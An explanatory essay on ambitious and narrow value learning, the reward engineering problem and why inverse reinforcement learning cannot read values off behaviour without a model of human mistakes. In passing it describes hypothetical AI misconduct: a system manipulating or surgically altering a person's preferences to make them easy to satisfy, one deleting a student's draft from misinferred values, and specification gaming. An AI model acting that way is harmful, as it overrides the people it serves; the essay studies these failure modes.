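# Ambitious value learning and its objections: what changes when the overseer is assumed to be smarter than the system

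## What are ambitious value learning and direct supervision?

Ambitious value learning is a proposal in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. It has an AI system observe human behaviour, infer an explicit mathematical description of what people care about, and then act to satisfy that description as fully as it can. If all goes well, the system serves people better than they could have served themselves. Direct supervision is a proposal for training a system in which an overseer examines and scores what the system has done, and the training pushes it towards behaviour that scores well. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, analysed direct supervision in 2016, assuming that the overseer is smarter than the system.

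### Rewards, policies and utilities

Both proposals use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical scores. At each step, the agent is in some state *s* and takes some action *a*. Its policy, usually written π, is its rule for choosing actions. For example, a delivery robot's policy might include stopping whenever a pedestrian comes within two metres. A reward function R(*s*, *a*) scores each action in each state. The robot might gain 1 point for each parcel it delivers and lose 100 for each collision. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many trials so that the total score rises.

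Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the goal as a formula. The agent should choose the policy that maximises

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0, \pi\right]$$

which is the total reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state $s_0$ and follows π until time *T*, averaged over everything that chance might do along the way. Nothing outside that sum counts. The design of the reward function therefore directly determines which policy the agent ends up with, a point that *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) makes in introducing the term. If a collision cost the delivery robot only 1 point, it would learn to barge through a crowd whenever doing so let it deliver two extra parcels.

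A utility function also assigns numbers, but to whole outcomes or courses of events. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the actions with the highest average utility, weighting each possible result by its probability. Murphy treats reinforcement learning as one instance of this principle. Rewards in reinforcement learning typically depend only on the present state, whereas a utility function can depend on the whole history. Suppose a patient recovers in two courses of events, but her doctor lies to her in one of them. The final state may be the same in both, yet a utility function over histories can rank one above the other.

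Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour appears to pursue. Someone who watches a driver slow down outside every school, even when she is late, may infer that she puts children's safety above punctuality. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) formalises this as the task of recovering a reward function from a set of expert demonstrations, each a record of successive states and actions. The function gives every pair of state and action a number, and the aim is to find the one that best explains what the expert did. An engineer can then train a new policy on the recovered function. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, copies the driver's actions without inferring their purpose.

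Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had two motives. First, reinforcement learning might model how humans and animals learn, and scientists would then want to know what reward the learner pursues. Second, an engineer who wants an agent to behave successfully in some domain needs to find a reward function for it. Ng and Russell knew that an agent could learn a policy by copying, but they held that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly. The problem as it stands has no unique answer, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

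### Learning a utility function worth maximising

Rohin Shah defined ambitious value learning in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), the first post in *Value Learning*, a sequence of essays he compiled, many of them by other people. In the comments, he wrote that he would argue that ambitious value learning was difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for".

Shah presents ambitious value learning as a solution to the specification problem, which is the problem of defining the behaviour we want from an AI system, as distinct from producing it. A definition can succeed even if it is hopelessly impractical, as long as it would determine what the system should do given infinite computing power or unlimited questions to a human. For example, "the move that leads to the best result under perfect play by both sides" completely defines the best opening move in chess, although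 no existing computer can search the game to the end to find it.

One reason to learn the definition from data, Shah argues, is that people are unlikely to get it right by thinking hard and writing it down, since even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results. Engineers have met many cases of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but not as intended. Machine learning, however, is good at using data to find the right hypothesis among a vast number of candidates. In ambitious value learning, the system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it.

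Shah assumes "by fiat" that the AI system maximises the expected value of some utility function that is an explicit part of the system. He notes the usual reasons for this assumption without defending them. One is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent whose choices under uncertainty meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. Another is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Expected utility maximisation is also a natural idealisation of reinforcement learning.

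He then assumes the system has as much computing power and data as it could use. This removes several problems that a real system would probably face. It might start acting on its estimate of the utility function while the estimate was still changing. It might meet situations unlike the ones it had learned from, where the learned function no longer held (distributional shift). Or the search for a good function, or for the actions that maximise it, might stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but poor overall. The remaining question is whether any amount of human behaviour can yield a utility function good enough to maximise. A positive answer would not be enough to build a safe AI system, since all these difficulties would return in practice.

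Shah makes the strange assumption that the experimenter can place a person in any simulated environment, however complicated, with false memories of her life so far, and see what she does. A reader objected that someone with a different past becomes a different person with different values, so such experiments could not produce one complete and consistent utility function. Shah suggested keeping the person's real memories and simulating experience only from the present onwards. But he accepted that if values do vary with experience in this way, the problem affects every design in which an AI system maximises some expected utility.

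People also contradict themselves, which leads some critics to deny that humans have a true utility function. Shah answers that one could in theory rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Another commenter replied that "best" here depends on a standard that nobody knows how to describe, and Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively. His argument shows that a utility function to aim for exists if the ranking does, but it doesn't help anyone find that function.

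Ambitious value learning aims for a system that can outperform the people it learns from. Much work on IRL aims at imitation, which at best matches human performance. A system that imitates a good doctor will prescribe what she would have prescribed, including her mistakes. If it instead inferred that she wants her patients to live long and healthy lives, it could choose a drug she has never heard of. To do this, it needs a mistake model, an account of how people's choices depart from what would serve their values. Without one, it would treat the doctor's errors as part of what she wants.

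### Narrow value learning

Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital, contrasts this programme with a more modest one. At the ambitious end of his spectrum, an AI system learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. Over months and years, it might adopt subgoals radically different from hers because they better achieve what she really wants. At the narrow end, the system learns that she is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct some of her errors, but only those she could recognise.

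Ambitious value learning has to settle questions on which people are unsure or inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against others', which kinds of creatures to care about, and how to value potential lives. Christiano doubts that there is a single "what I want" in many of these cases. A narrow learner can mostly avoid these questions. The worry about narrow learning is that a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. Christiano replies that some of people's intermediate goals are themselves powerful. A system could learn that its users want to stay in effective control of their AI systems, gain resources and understand the world better, and could use all its ingenuity to pursue those goals. People would keep control of the resources without having to settle the hard questions first.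 This requires the system to learn a robust notion of "control", and Christiano says that the relation between narrow value learning and the control of superintelligent systems is not well understood.

In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), Shah defines narrow value learning by behaviour. A narrow method produces the behaviour we want in some limited domain, and we don't expect it to carry over to novel circumstances, so copying a person's actions counts. A commenter pointed out that it would not count for Christiano, who had described learning a person's subgoals. Shah replied that he saw the two definitions as different ways of describing the same thing. Under both definitions, the system learns what a person wants in a limited task or over the near term, without a full account of her values.

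A narrow value learning system that learns from people's preferences between behaviours can outperform those people because, as Shah observes, a supervisor can often tell whether a behaviour is what she wanted even when she could not have performed it. There is no sharp boundary between narrow and ambitious value learning. A program that works out which food someone likes is very narrow, and one that works out her life goals and helps her reach them is far less so. If the domain includes all possible inputs, the result amounts to ambitious value learning together with some way of producing the behaviour it defines.

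Current practice is closer to the narrow end. Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers as the training signal. According to the handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the field justifies and studies these methods in terms of models' performance on specific skills, and does not measure how closely the models match specific values.

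### The reward engineering problem

Developers usually train reinforcement learning agents on narrow tasks with simple goals, but they may one day want agents that behave well in open-ended settings where no simple goal is available. They would then have to decide what to reward. In a 2016 analysis, Christiano called this the reward engineering problem, a name he took from the researcher Daniel Dewey.

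In each episode, an agent A interacts with an environment and produces a transcript, τ. An evaluation turns the transcript into a reward *r* between 0 and 1, which A learns to maximize. If A's task were to write software, the transcript might contain every file it opened and every line it wrote, and a reward of 0.9 would mean it did the job well. The evaluator can use any available tools and can call any number of times on a second agent, H, which is "smarter" than A and makes "good" decisions. The problem is to design the evaluation so that A's best strategy is to make good decisions too.

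This is also an idealisation, because Christiano allows the evaluation to be so demanding that nobody could carry it out after every episode. A working system would need further techniques for learning from occasional rewards and avoiding rare disasters. Christiano also assumes at this stage that H exists. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) placed the problem among the open questions of a larger scheme, in which the smarter H would come from amplification, which makes an overseer more capable by giving it time, helpers or AI assistance. Taylor et al. (2016) listed the related open problem of how to train reinforcement learners to act in ways that intelligent overseers can meaningfully assess.

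Christiano considers three ways to use H:

- In direct supervision, H looks at A's behaviour and estimates how good it is, and A learns to maximise H's estimates. H may also compare two behaviours instead of scoring one alone.
- In imitation learning, H performs the task many times, and A learns to produce transcripts that resemble H's.
- In inverse reinforcement learning, H again performs the task, but the evaluator infers the reward function that H is approximately maximising and uses it to score A.

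Both proposals can use IRL. In ambitious value learning, the system studies people it will surpass, whereas in Christiano's problem the demonstrator is already better than the agent.

### What "smarter" can mean

Christiano puts "smarter" in quotation marks, and the word can cover at least three advantages. An overseer may be more skilled at the task, as a grandmaster is more skilled than her pupil. An overseer may also know more about the particular action under review, though skill does not guarantee this. An auditor may be a much better accountant than the clerk whose books she checks, but the clerk knows which invoice he made up. Finally, an overseer may be better at judging results. A diner who cannot cook can still tell which of two soups tastes better, and Shah's remark about supervisors who recognise behaviour they could not produce relies on the same ability.

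Skill and judgement need not go together, so a capability gap (the difference in ability between overseer and agent) can in principle favour the agent in skill and the overseer in judgement. Direct supervision depends above all on information. In Christiano's analysis, it requires H to know more than A about what is good, and he regards that as only superficially plausible even when H is smarter overall. Ambitious value learning expects the machine to surpass people at planning and acting, while people remain the source of the standard for judging its plans.

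Still, ambitious value learning is meant for systems more capable than the people they learn from, whereas direct supervision, as Christiano posed it, assumes an overseer more capable than the system. Both face serious objections, which Shah compared in January 2019 with this difference in mind. Which objections arise because the machine is more capable than the overseer, and which would remain if the overseer were more capable?

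## Can human values be read off human behaviour?

Ambitious value learning can work only if enough behaviour determines which utility function a person has. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell had already described an obstacle they called degeneracy, which is that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. A constant reward function, for instance, fits any behaviour. If a driver would score the same whatever she did, every way of driving would be optimal, including her own.

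### Many reward functions for one policy

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's central theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward function *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here *R* lists the reward for arriving in each state. The matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy π and under action *a*. *I* is the identity matrix, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Multiplying *R* by $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ gives the long-run value of each state to an agent that keeps following π. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the policy's action leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to. Any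 *R* that satisfies the inequality explains the behaviour, including one that is zero for every state.

Amin and Singh give two reasons why many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The first, which they call representational unidentifiability, comes from the way people write rewards down. For example, doubling every reward or adding 10 to each changes no decision. They also put the constant reward function in this category. No experiment can exclude it, because an agent with no preferences may happen to behave exactly like one that has them.

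Experimental unidentifiability arises when an agent's environment never presents a choice that would reveal its preferences. A man who walks to work along the river may love the river, or the river path may be the shortest. If the council opened a shorter road, his next walk would show which explanation was right. Amin and Singh proved that a learner who can rearrange the environment at will, keeping the same states and actions, needs only a small number of such experiments to remove this kind of ambiguity completely. Shah's thought experiment with simulated environments gives the learner this power. If people always acted optimally, unlimited data would come close to solving the problem.

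Learners usually watch an expert in a single environment, however, and there more data of the same kind doesn't help. Recent work describes the limit precisely for a "soft-optimal" expert, who chooses better actions more often than worse ones but does not always choose the best. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), such behaviour identifies the reward only up to an arbitrary function of the state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits:

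$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]$$

The first term depends on how often the expert chooses action *a* in state *s* at time *t*, which a learner can observe. The function ν is the value to the expert of being in each state, and *s′* is the next state. Any ν that is zero at the end fits the observed behaviour. The data show how strongly the expert prefers one action to another in a given state, but not how much she values being in that state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends only on differences in value between the actions available in a state, so raising all their values by the same amount doesn't change it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general sets of states and actions, and adds that rewards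 can also vary freely in situations the expert's behaviour never leads to.

Researchers can still get a single answer by adopting a convention, such as fixing the average reward in each state or preferring a reward function with few non-zero entries. But the convention gives no reason to think that the answer describes what the expert cares about.

How much this matters depends on how the reward function will be used. The candidate reward functions all imply the same behaviour in the environment where the learner collected the data, but they can imply different behaviour elsewhere. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a three-action example in which an engineer wants to transfer an expert's policy to a new environment. If the size of the rewards is unlimited, then whatever policy the engineer picks there, some reward function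 that fits the demonstrations makes it arbitrarily bad. This is a problem for ambitious value learning, which aims at plans that no person has carried out.

Other results are more encouraging. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer to new environments, even if it is not fully identified, when the learner has seen environments that differ enough in how actions lead from state to state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes several imperfect demonstrators instead of an optimal one. It shows that the set of possible rewards shrinks as the number of demonstrators grows, and gives conditions for recovering the true reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks only a reward that preserves strategic behaviour in games with several players, and shows that observing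 a single fixed pair of policies may not be enough even for this weaker goal.

All of these methods assume some link between what the demonstrator wants and what she does. They may assume that she is perfectly rational, noisily rational, or imperfect within limits. But people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and nobody has a full account of them.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without assuming such a link. They let it know everything about the person's behaviour: what she would do in every possible situation, including situations that will never occur. Watching her could then teach it nothing more. (Christiano calls much the same setting the easy goal inference problem.)

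A person can be modelled as a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. The learner has to infer both *p* and *R* from π alone.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof pairs any reward function *R* with a planner that produces the policy π whatever the reward. For example, if a woman eats lunch at her desk every day, her behaviour is consistent with wanting only to count blades of grass and having a planner that turns this desire into eating at her desk.

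Suppose that Alice, offered cake or salad, always takes the cake. The paper describes three simple kinds of pair that are compatible with any policy, and they give three explanations of her choice:

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How she chooses | What a machine that served her wants would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Cake |
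| Anti-rational salad-lover | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Salad |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the cake regardless of reward | Either |

Watching Alice at more lunches will not show which explanation is right, nor will offering her soup, hiding the salad or charging her £50 for the cake. Each explanation can be extended to fit any choice she makes. The rational Alice gets a reward of 1 for that choice, the anti-rational Alice gets −1 for it, and the Alice who acts from habit is assigned another habit. Amin and Singh's remedy of varying the environment fails here because it assumes the agent is optimal.

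A cautious machine might try to choose a policy that does tolerably well whichever explanation is true. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show how little this can achieve. A policy's regret is the difference between the best possible total reward and the total the policy earns. If every reward function remains possible, then for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. For example, if each meal may be worth anything from −1 to 1 to Alice, a machine that always serves cake risks a regret of 2, because cake may be worth −1 and salad 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them cuts the worst expected regret to 1, exactly half, and no policy can do better.

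Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Behaviour is a fact about what Alice does. To infer what would be good for her, the learner also needs a premise about how the two relate.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Scientists prefer simple hypotheses when an unlimited number fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this method doesn't work for inferring values from behaviour, so it can't rule out explanations like the anti-rational salad-lover.

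They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for Alice's complete policy is a million bits long. Running the planner of a compatible pair on its reward function produces that policy and takes only a short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The three explanations in the table come very close to this limit because each is just the policy plus a few lines of code. For the creature of habit, the extra code is "ignore the reward and do this". All three are therefore among the simplest explanations of everything Alice does.

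Most people who know Alice would explain her lunch differently. They might say that she enjoys cake but wants to stay healthy, and that she finds cake hard to resist when she sees the icing. This account has to specify how much she values her health, how much icing sways her, and whether it sways her more when she is tired. Psychologists have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would include thousands of such quantities. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy does not contain all of this information, because people who agree about what Alice does can still disagree about which of her actions are mistakes. If they are right, the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, and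 a rule that favours simplicity will reject it.

This last step is a conjecture, which the paper supports with qualitative arguments. A proof would need a formal definition of a "reasonable" explanation, and anyone who had one would have largely solved the original problem. But even if the reasonable explanation turned out to be quite short, another explanation of nearly the same length would produce the same behaviour. It reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse it back, which adds little more than a couple of minus signs to the program. Under this second explanation, Alice wants to avoid everything she wanted under the first.

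Complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could contrive a language in which the correct explanation of Alice is the single symbol "0" and all others are enormously long. The result therefore holds for "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform operations such as changing a sign or picking the largest number. This restriction is mild, although "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

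Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones would not exclude the creature of habit, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or of the reward alone would still allow some degenerate pairs, because each pair keeps one of the two trivially simple. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that planner and reward should be about equally complex. That would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as an Alice who is a creature of habit on weekdays and perfectly rational at weekends.

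The reason simplicity works in physics does not carry over to preferences. A follow-up essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, considers two physical theories that make identical predictions. The more complicated one may be less probable, but physicists lose nothing by using it because its predictions are just as good. However, two explanations of Alice's preferences can agree on everything she will ever do and still imply opposite actions for a machine meant to help her.

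### What would settle the question

People constantly attribute wants and mistakes to one another, and they often agree. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, which concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One reply to the objection is to find such assumptions and write them into the system by hand. For example, the assumption that people usually prefer the meals they choose would be enough to rule out the anti-rational salad-lover.

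*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes a more elaborate version that Armstrong has sketched. The system would collect partial preferences, simple judgements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. Some would be about ordinary things and others about what the person would like their own preferences to be. The system would sort these judgements into levels and combine them, from the top down, into a utility function over whole histories of the world. Someone still has to decide which judgements count and how to combine them, and human opinion gives uneven guidance on this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments in which people disagreed about which choices in a gambling problem were rational, and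 some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The assumptions may not have to be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference* (2022) finds that, under certain conditions on the model of the human, a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward that a system infers. Its experiments used simulated biases in simple grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and then demonstrations by real people. The result is useful to a designer whose model is already close to the truth, but it doesn't show how to get that close. Human life may also lack a well-defined goal like the one in Lunar Lander.

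Another reply is to use several kinds of evidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends interactive feedback, in which the system asks people to judge particular behaviours. Their answers can show what matters to them and what does not. The survey also notes that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, a man who drives fast may want his self-driving car to drive cautiously, and he can say so when asked.

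But answering a question is also behaviour. Alice's policy already includes what she would say in reply to every possible question, so the theorem applies to her answers too. If she says "I prefer cake", the anti-rational Alice would have said the same. Her words become evidence about her values only if the system assumes that she is sincere and knows what she wants, at least on that topic. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in current practice, anyone who learns a reward function from human feedback assumes, openly or not, a model of how people form preferences, and that a poor model risks a poor reward function. The paper tests whether people can be influenced to express preferences in the way the model assumes.

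Looking inside the brain might also help to identify a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice holds a full house, so Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and her action fits both. An observer could distinguish them by examining the algorithm in her head. If she wants the money, the algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. If she wants to lose, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

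This works only if the investigator knows which quantity in the algorithm stands for Alice's chance of winning. A programmer may have labelled that quantity in a computer program, but nobody has labelled the brain, and saying that a pattern of neurons represents a belief or a desire is already an interpretation. The brain may also have no part that holds preferences as such. Preferences may be something that an observer computes from many parts at once, and different observers could compute them differently.

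*Humans have no values*, an earlier, informal version of the argument, shows that even complete knowledge of an agent's algorithm can leave its values undetermined. It describes an agent that repeatedly presses button 0. If an outsider presses a button marked X, the agent switches to pressing button 1, and if he presses X again, it switches back. This is the agent's entire program. The agent might want to press button 0, in which case X works like forced brain surgery. It might want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from a constraint. Or X might change what it wants. Nothing in the program favours one of these interpretations over the others.

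### Is there one utility function to find?

People do not have an X button, but their experiences change them, as the commenter Wei Dai had objected to Shah. Shah's suggestion of starting from the person as she is today accounts for her past experiences but not her future ones. Suppose she is about to hear one of two persuasive moral arguments. After the first, she may care most about the suffering of animals, and after the second, about her duties to her family. Shah broadly agreed that even a person's considered goals depend on such accidents.

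Another commenter agreed, but hoped that the order in which he heard arguments would rarely make him stop caring about something he now considered very important. He also doubted that behaviour was the right evidence. Someone who watched him in many environments might conclude that he wanted comfort, romance and the esteem of others. He agreed that he did want these things in a sense, but he identified with the ideals he had chosen on reflection and would change himself to pursue them better if he could. A value learner has to decide which of these wants and ideals count as his values. Dai was less pessimistic than his objection suggests, and proposed first learning how people would like to work out their values.

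A third participant in the discussion suggested that, if experience changes values in regular ways, a system might learn the distribution of values that a person could come to hold. Shah replied that by a "true human utility function" he meant a single function that leads to the best outcome when maximised perfectly, and a distribution does not provide one. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each possible future self.

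The problem becomes more serious when the system can affect what people experience. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can override a person's behaviour, by means ranging from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. The machine may think her behaviour after the intervention is very unlikely to express her true values, but still expect to gain by intervening if it can give her wants that are extremely easy to satisfy while doing little damage to the ones she probably had before. If she was irrational, it also gains by making her pursue her own goals with perfect efficiency, whether or not she would have agreed.

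Shah's other answer is that a ranking of action sequences is enough to define a utility function. Given the ranking, the function is easy to construct, so all the difficulty lies in getting the ranking. The function can give 1 for every action in the best sequence and 0 for any other, which is how Armstrong and Mindermann build the reward function of the rational cake-lover. Shah added that missing the ideal need not be a disaster, because a system that aimed at a slightly wrong function might do only slightly worse. That may be so, but it assumes there is some way to tell slightly wrong functions from very wrong ones.

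A ranking also requires that any two courses of events be comparable. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that human values may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale on which to weigh them. For example, a woman who can become a nurse in her home town or a musician abroad might find neither life better than the other. If the two were equal in value, an extra £100 a year for nursing would make that life better, but she might still find neither better. A utility function can't represent her view, because it gives each life a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

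Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by words such as "kind" or "dignified", which both describe and evaluate. They deny that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility, which removes one of the usual reasons for assuming that an ideal system would need a utility function. They propose that developers align AI systems with standards suited to the systems' social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Such an assistant would need an agreed account of what a good assistant does, rather than a complete ranking of possible futures. People would have to supply that account themselves, because the standards are to be agreed on rather than inferred from behaviour.

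## Why does doing better than people require a model of their mistakes?

A system could imitate people without knowing what they want. In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015), Christiano considered what it would take to do better than them. Like Armstrong and Mindermann after him, he assumed that the designers had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do. The designers' task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what that person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem because no real project would have so much to work with, but he thought researchers had made very little headway on it. He considered it very tough even when the person makes only simple decisions in a toy universe.

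### From prediction to improvement

Suppose the table records a club chess player's moves. A machine that follows it exactly will play as she does, blunders included. A more accurate model of her won't make the machine stronger, because perfect accuracy leads, as Christiano puts it, "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To win more games than she does, the machine must sometimes make a move that is not in the table. Its designers then need a reason to treat her move as a mistake and not as something she wanted. The rules of chess provide one by defining winning, but nobody has written such rules for the rest of her life.

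A model of a person's mistakes specifies which of their behaviour the machine should discard and, by implication, which it should keep. Everything the machine does better than the person comes from this distinction, which is why Christiano calls the model "the main affair".

Engineers cannot learn a model of people's mistakes the way they learn most things from data. Machine learning usually selects models by how well they predict, and predicting a foolish decision in the data counts as much as predicting a wise one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case. People offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days typically choose to wait for the $110, but when the thirtieth day comes, some of them take the $100. A good model of these people predicts both choices, but its accuracy does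 not show which one was the mistake.

Writing the model by hand looks no easier to Christiano. The mistake models in use are very simple, and most are a rational agent with random noise added. He argues that human decisions come from messy, interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and that fully describing how they depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would probably be as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour. Cognitive science might establish what the brain optimises, but he thinks it is much more likely to show that the question is not well defined. If there is a principled answer, his best guess is something like "reproductive success", which nobody wants a machine to pursue on their behalf.

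Christiano also expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour without solving the problem of mistakes. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a large language model, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models did, which supports the first half of Christiano's forecast. The second half also holds so far, but Centaur doesn't test it, because they trained it only to match what participants chose, not to separate mistakes from preferences. A prediction that a participant will grab the $100 counts as correct if she grabs it, even if she regrets it the next day.

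### The noisy-choice model

The most common mistake model in IRL is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q(s,b))}$$

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, counting the immediate reward and the best that can follow, and *b* runs over the available actions. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best action.

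Suppose a student watches videos on 70% of evenings and studies on the other 30%. According to the formula, the ratio of these probabilities, 7/3, equals the exponential of β times the difference in value. With β = 1, this makes videos worth ln(7/3), or about 0.85, more to her than studying. A machine that maximises the inferred values will schedule videos every evening instead of 70% of them, because under the model, the evenings she spent studying were mistakes.

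But the student may want to study, watch videos because her phone is within reach, and regret it the next morning. Another model could make studying worth 1 more than videos but add a pull of 1.85 towards the phone. The net pull is again 0.85, so this model also predicts videos on 70% of evenings, but a machine that relied on it would schedule study every night. The two models are planner-reward pairs of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and no record of her evenings can show which is right.

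We also need a model of her mistakes to infer what she wants from her other behaviour. If she deletes the video app on Sunday afternoon, most people would conclude that she really wants to study. They would be assuming, sensibly, that a choice she makes calmly and in advance is less likely to be mistaken than one she makes on a tired evening.

The noisy-choice model assumes that errors are random, so a learner that uses it tends to mistake a regular error for a preference. Shah explained this in an interview with Daniel Filan, a researcher who hosts a podcast on AI alignment. To recognize the error, the learner would have to assume that the person flips a coin each time she is in that situation and that it always comes up tails. It is far more likely to infer that she likes what she does. Shah's example was someone who eats cake despite caring about her health. Filan objected that eating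 some cake is compatible with wanting a long life, and that the same person puts on her seat belt. Shah agreed, but replied that a system that assumed perfect rationality would infer from these two facts that she wants to avoid violent accidents but doesn't mind dying of whatever cake causes. A learner can always explain a mistake as deliberate by adding another distinction of this sort.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the noisy-choice model can tolerate. If a person takes the best action more often than any other in every state, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will find a reward function with the right optimal policies, however she distributes her remaining choices. The learner must also be correct about her environment and how she discounts the future. A wrong value of β does no harm. With β = 2, the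 student's apparent preference for videos falls from 0.85 to 0.42, but the machine's schedule stays the same. A surgeon whose hand slips in one operation out of ten satisfies the condition. If studying is really best for the student, she does not satisfy it, because she studies on only 30% of evenings, and the learner wrongly concludes that she prefers videos.

### What happens when the mistake model is wrong

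A learner that doesn't model procrastination can misjudge what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans's *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) simulates a woman who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last. The effort of writing is fixed, and a learner has to infer how much she values finishing. A rational agent would either start on the first day or never start. The first learner assumed she was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it was almost certain that finishing mattered less to her than avoiding the work. When she finally wrote the paper, it attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate, so it had learned almost nothing from the nine days. A second learner allowed for the possibility that she discounted the future hyperbolically, giving extra weight to whatever is immediate,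 and it never became confident that she didn't care.

Adding a known bias to a model of a person helps only if it is the bias behind that person's mistakes. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Psychologists call such underestimates the planning fallacy. A system that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that she enjoys writing through the night. It could then delete her draft to let her enjoy writing it again.

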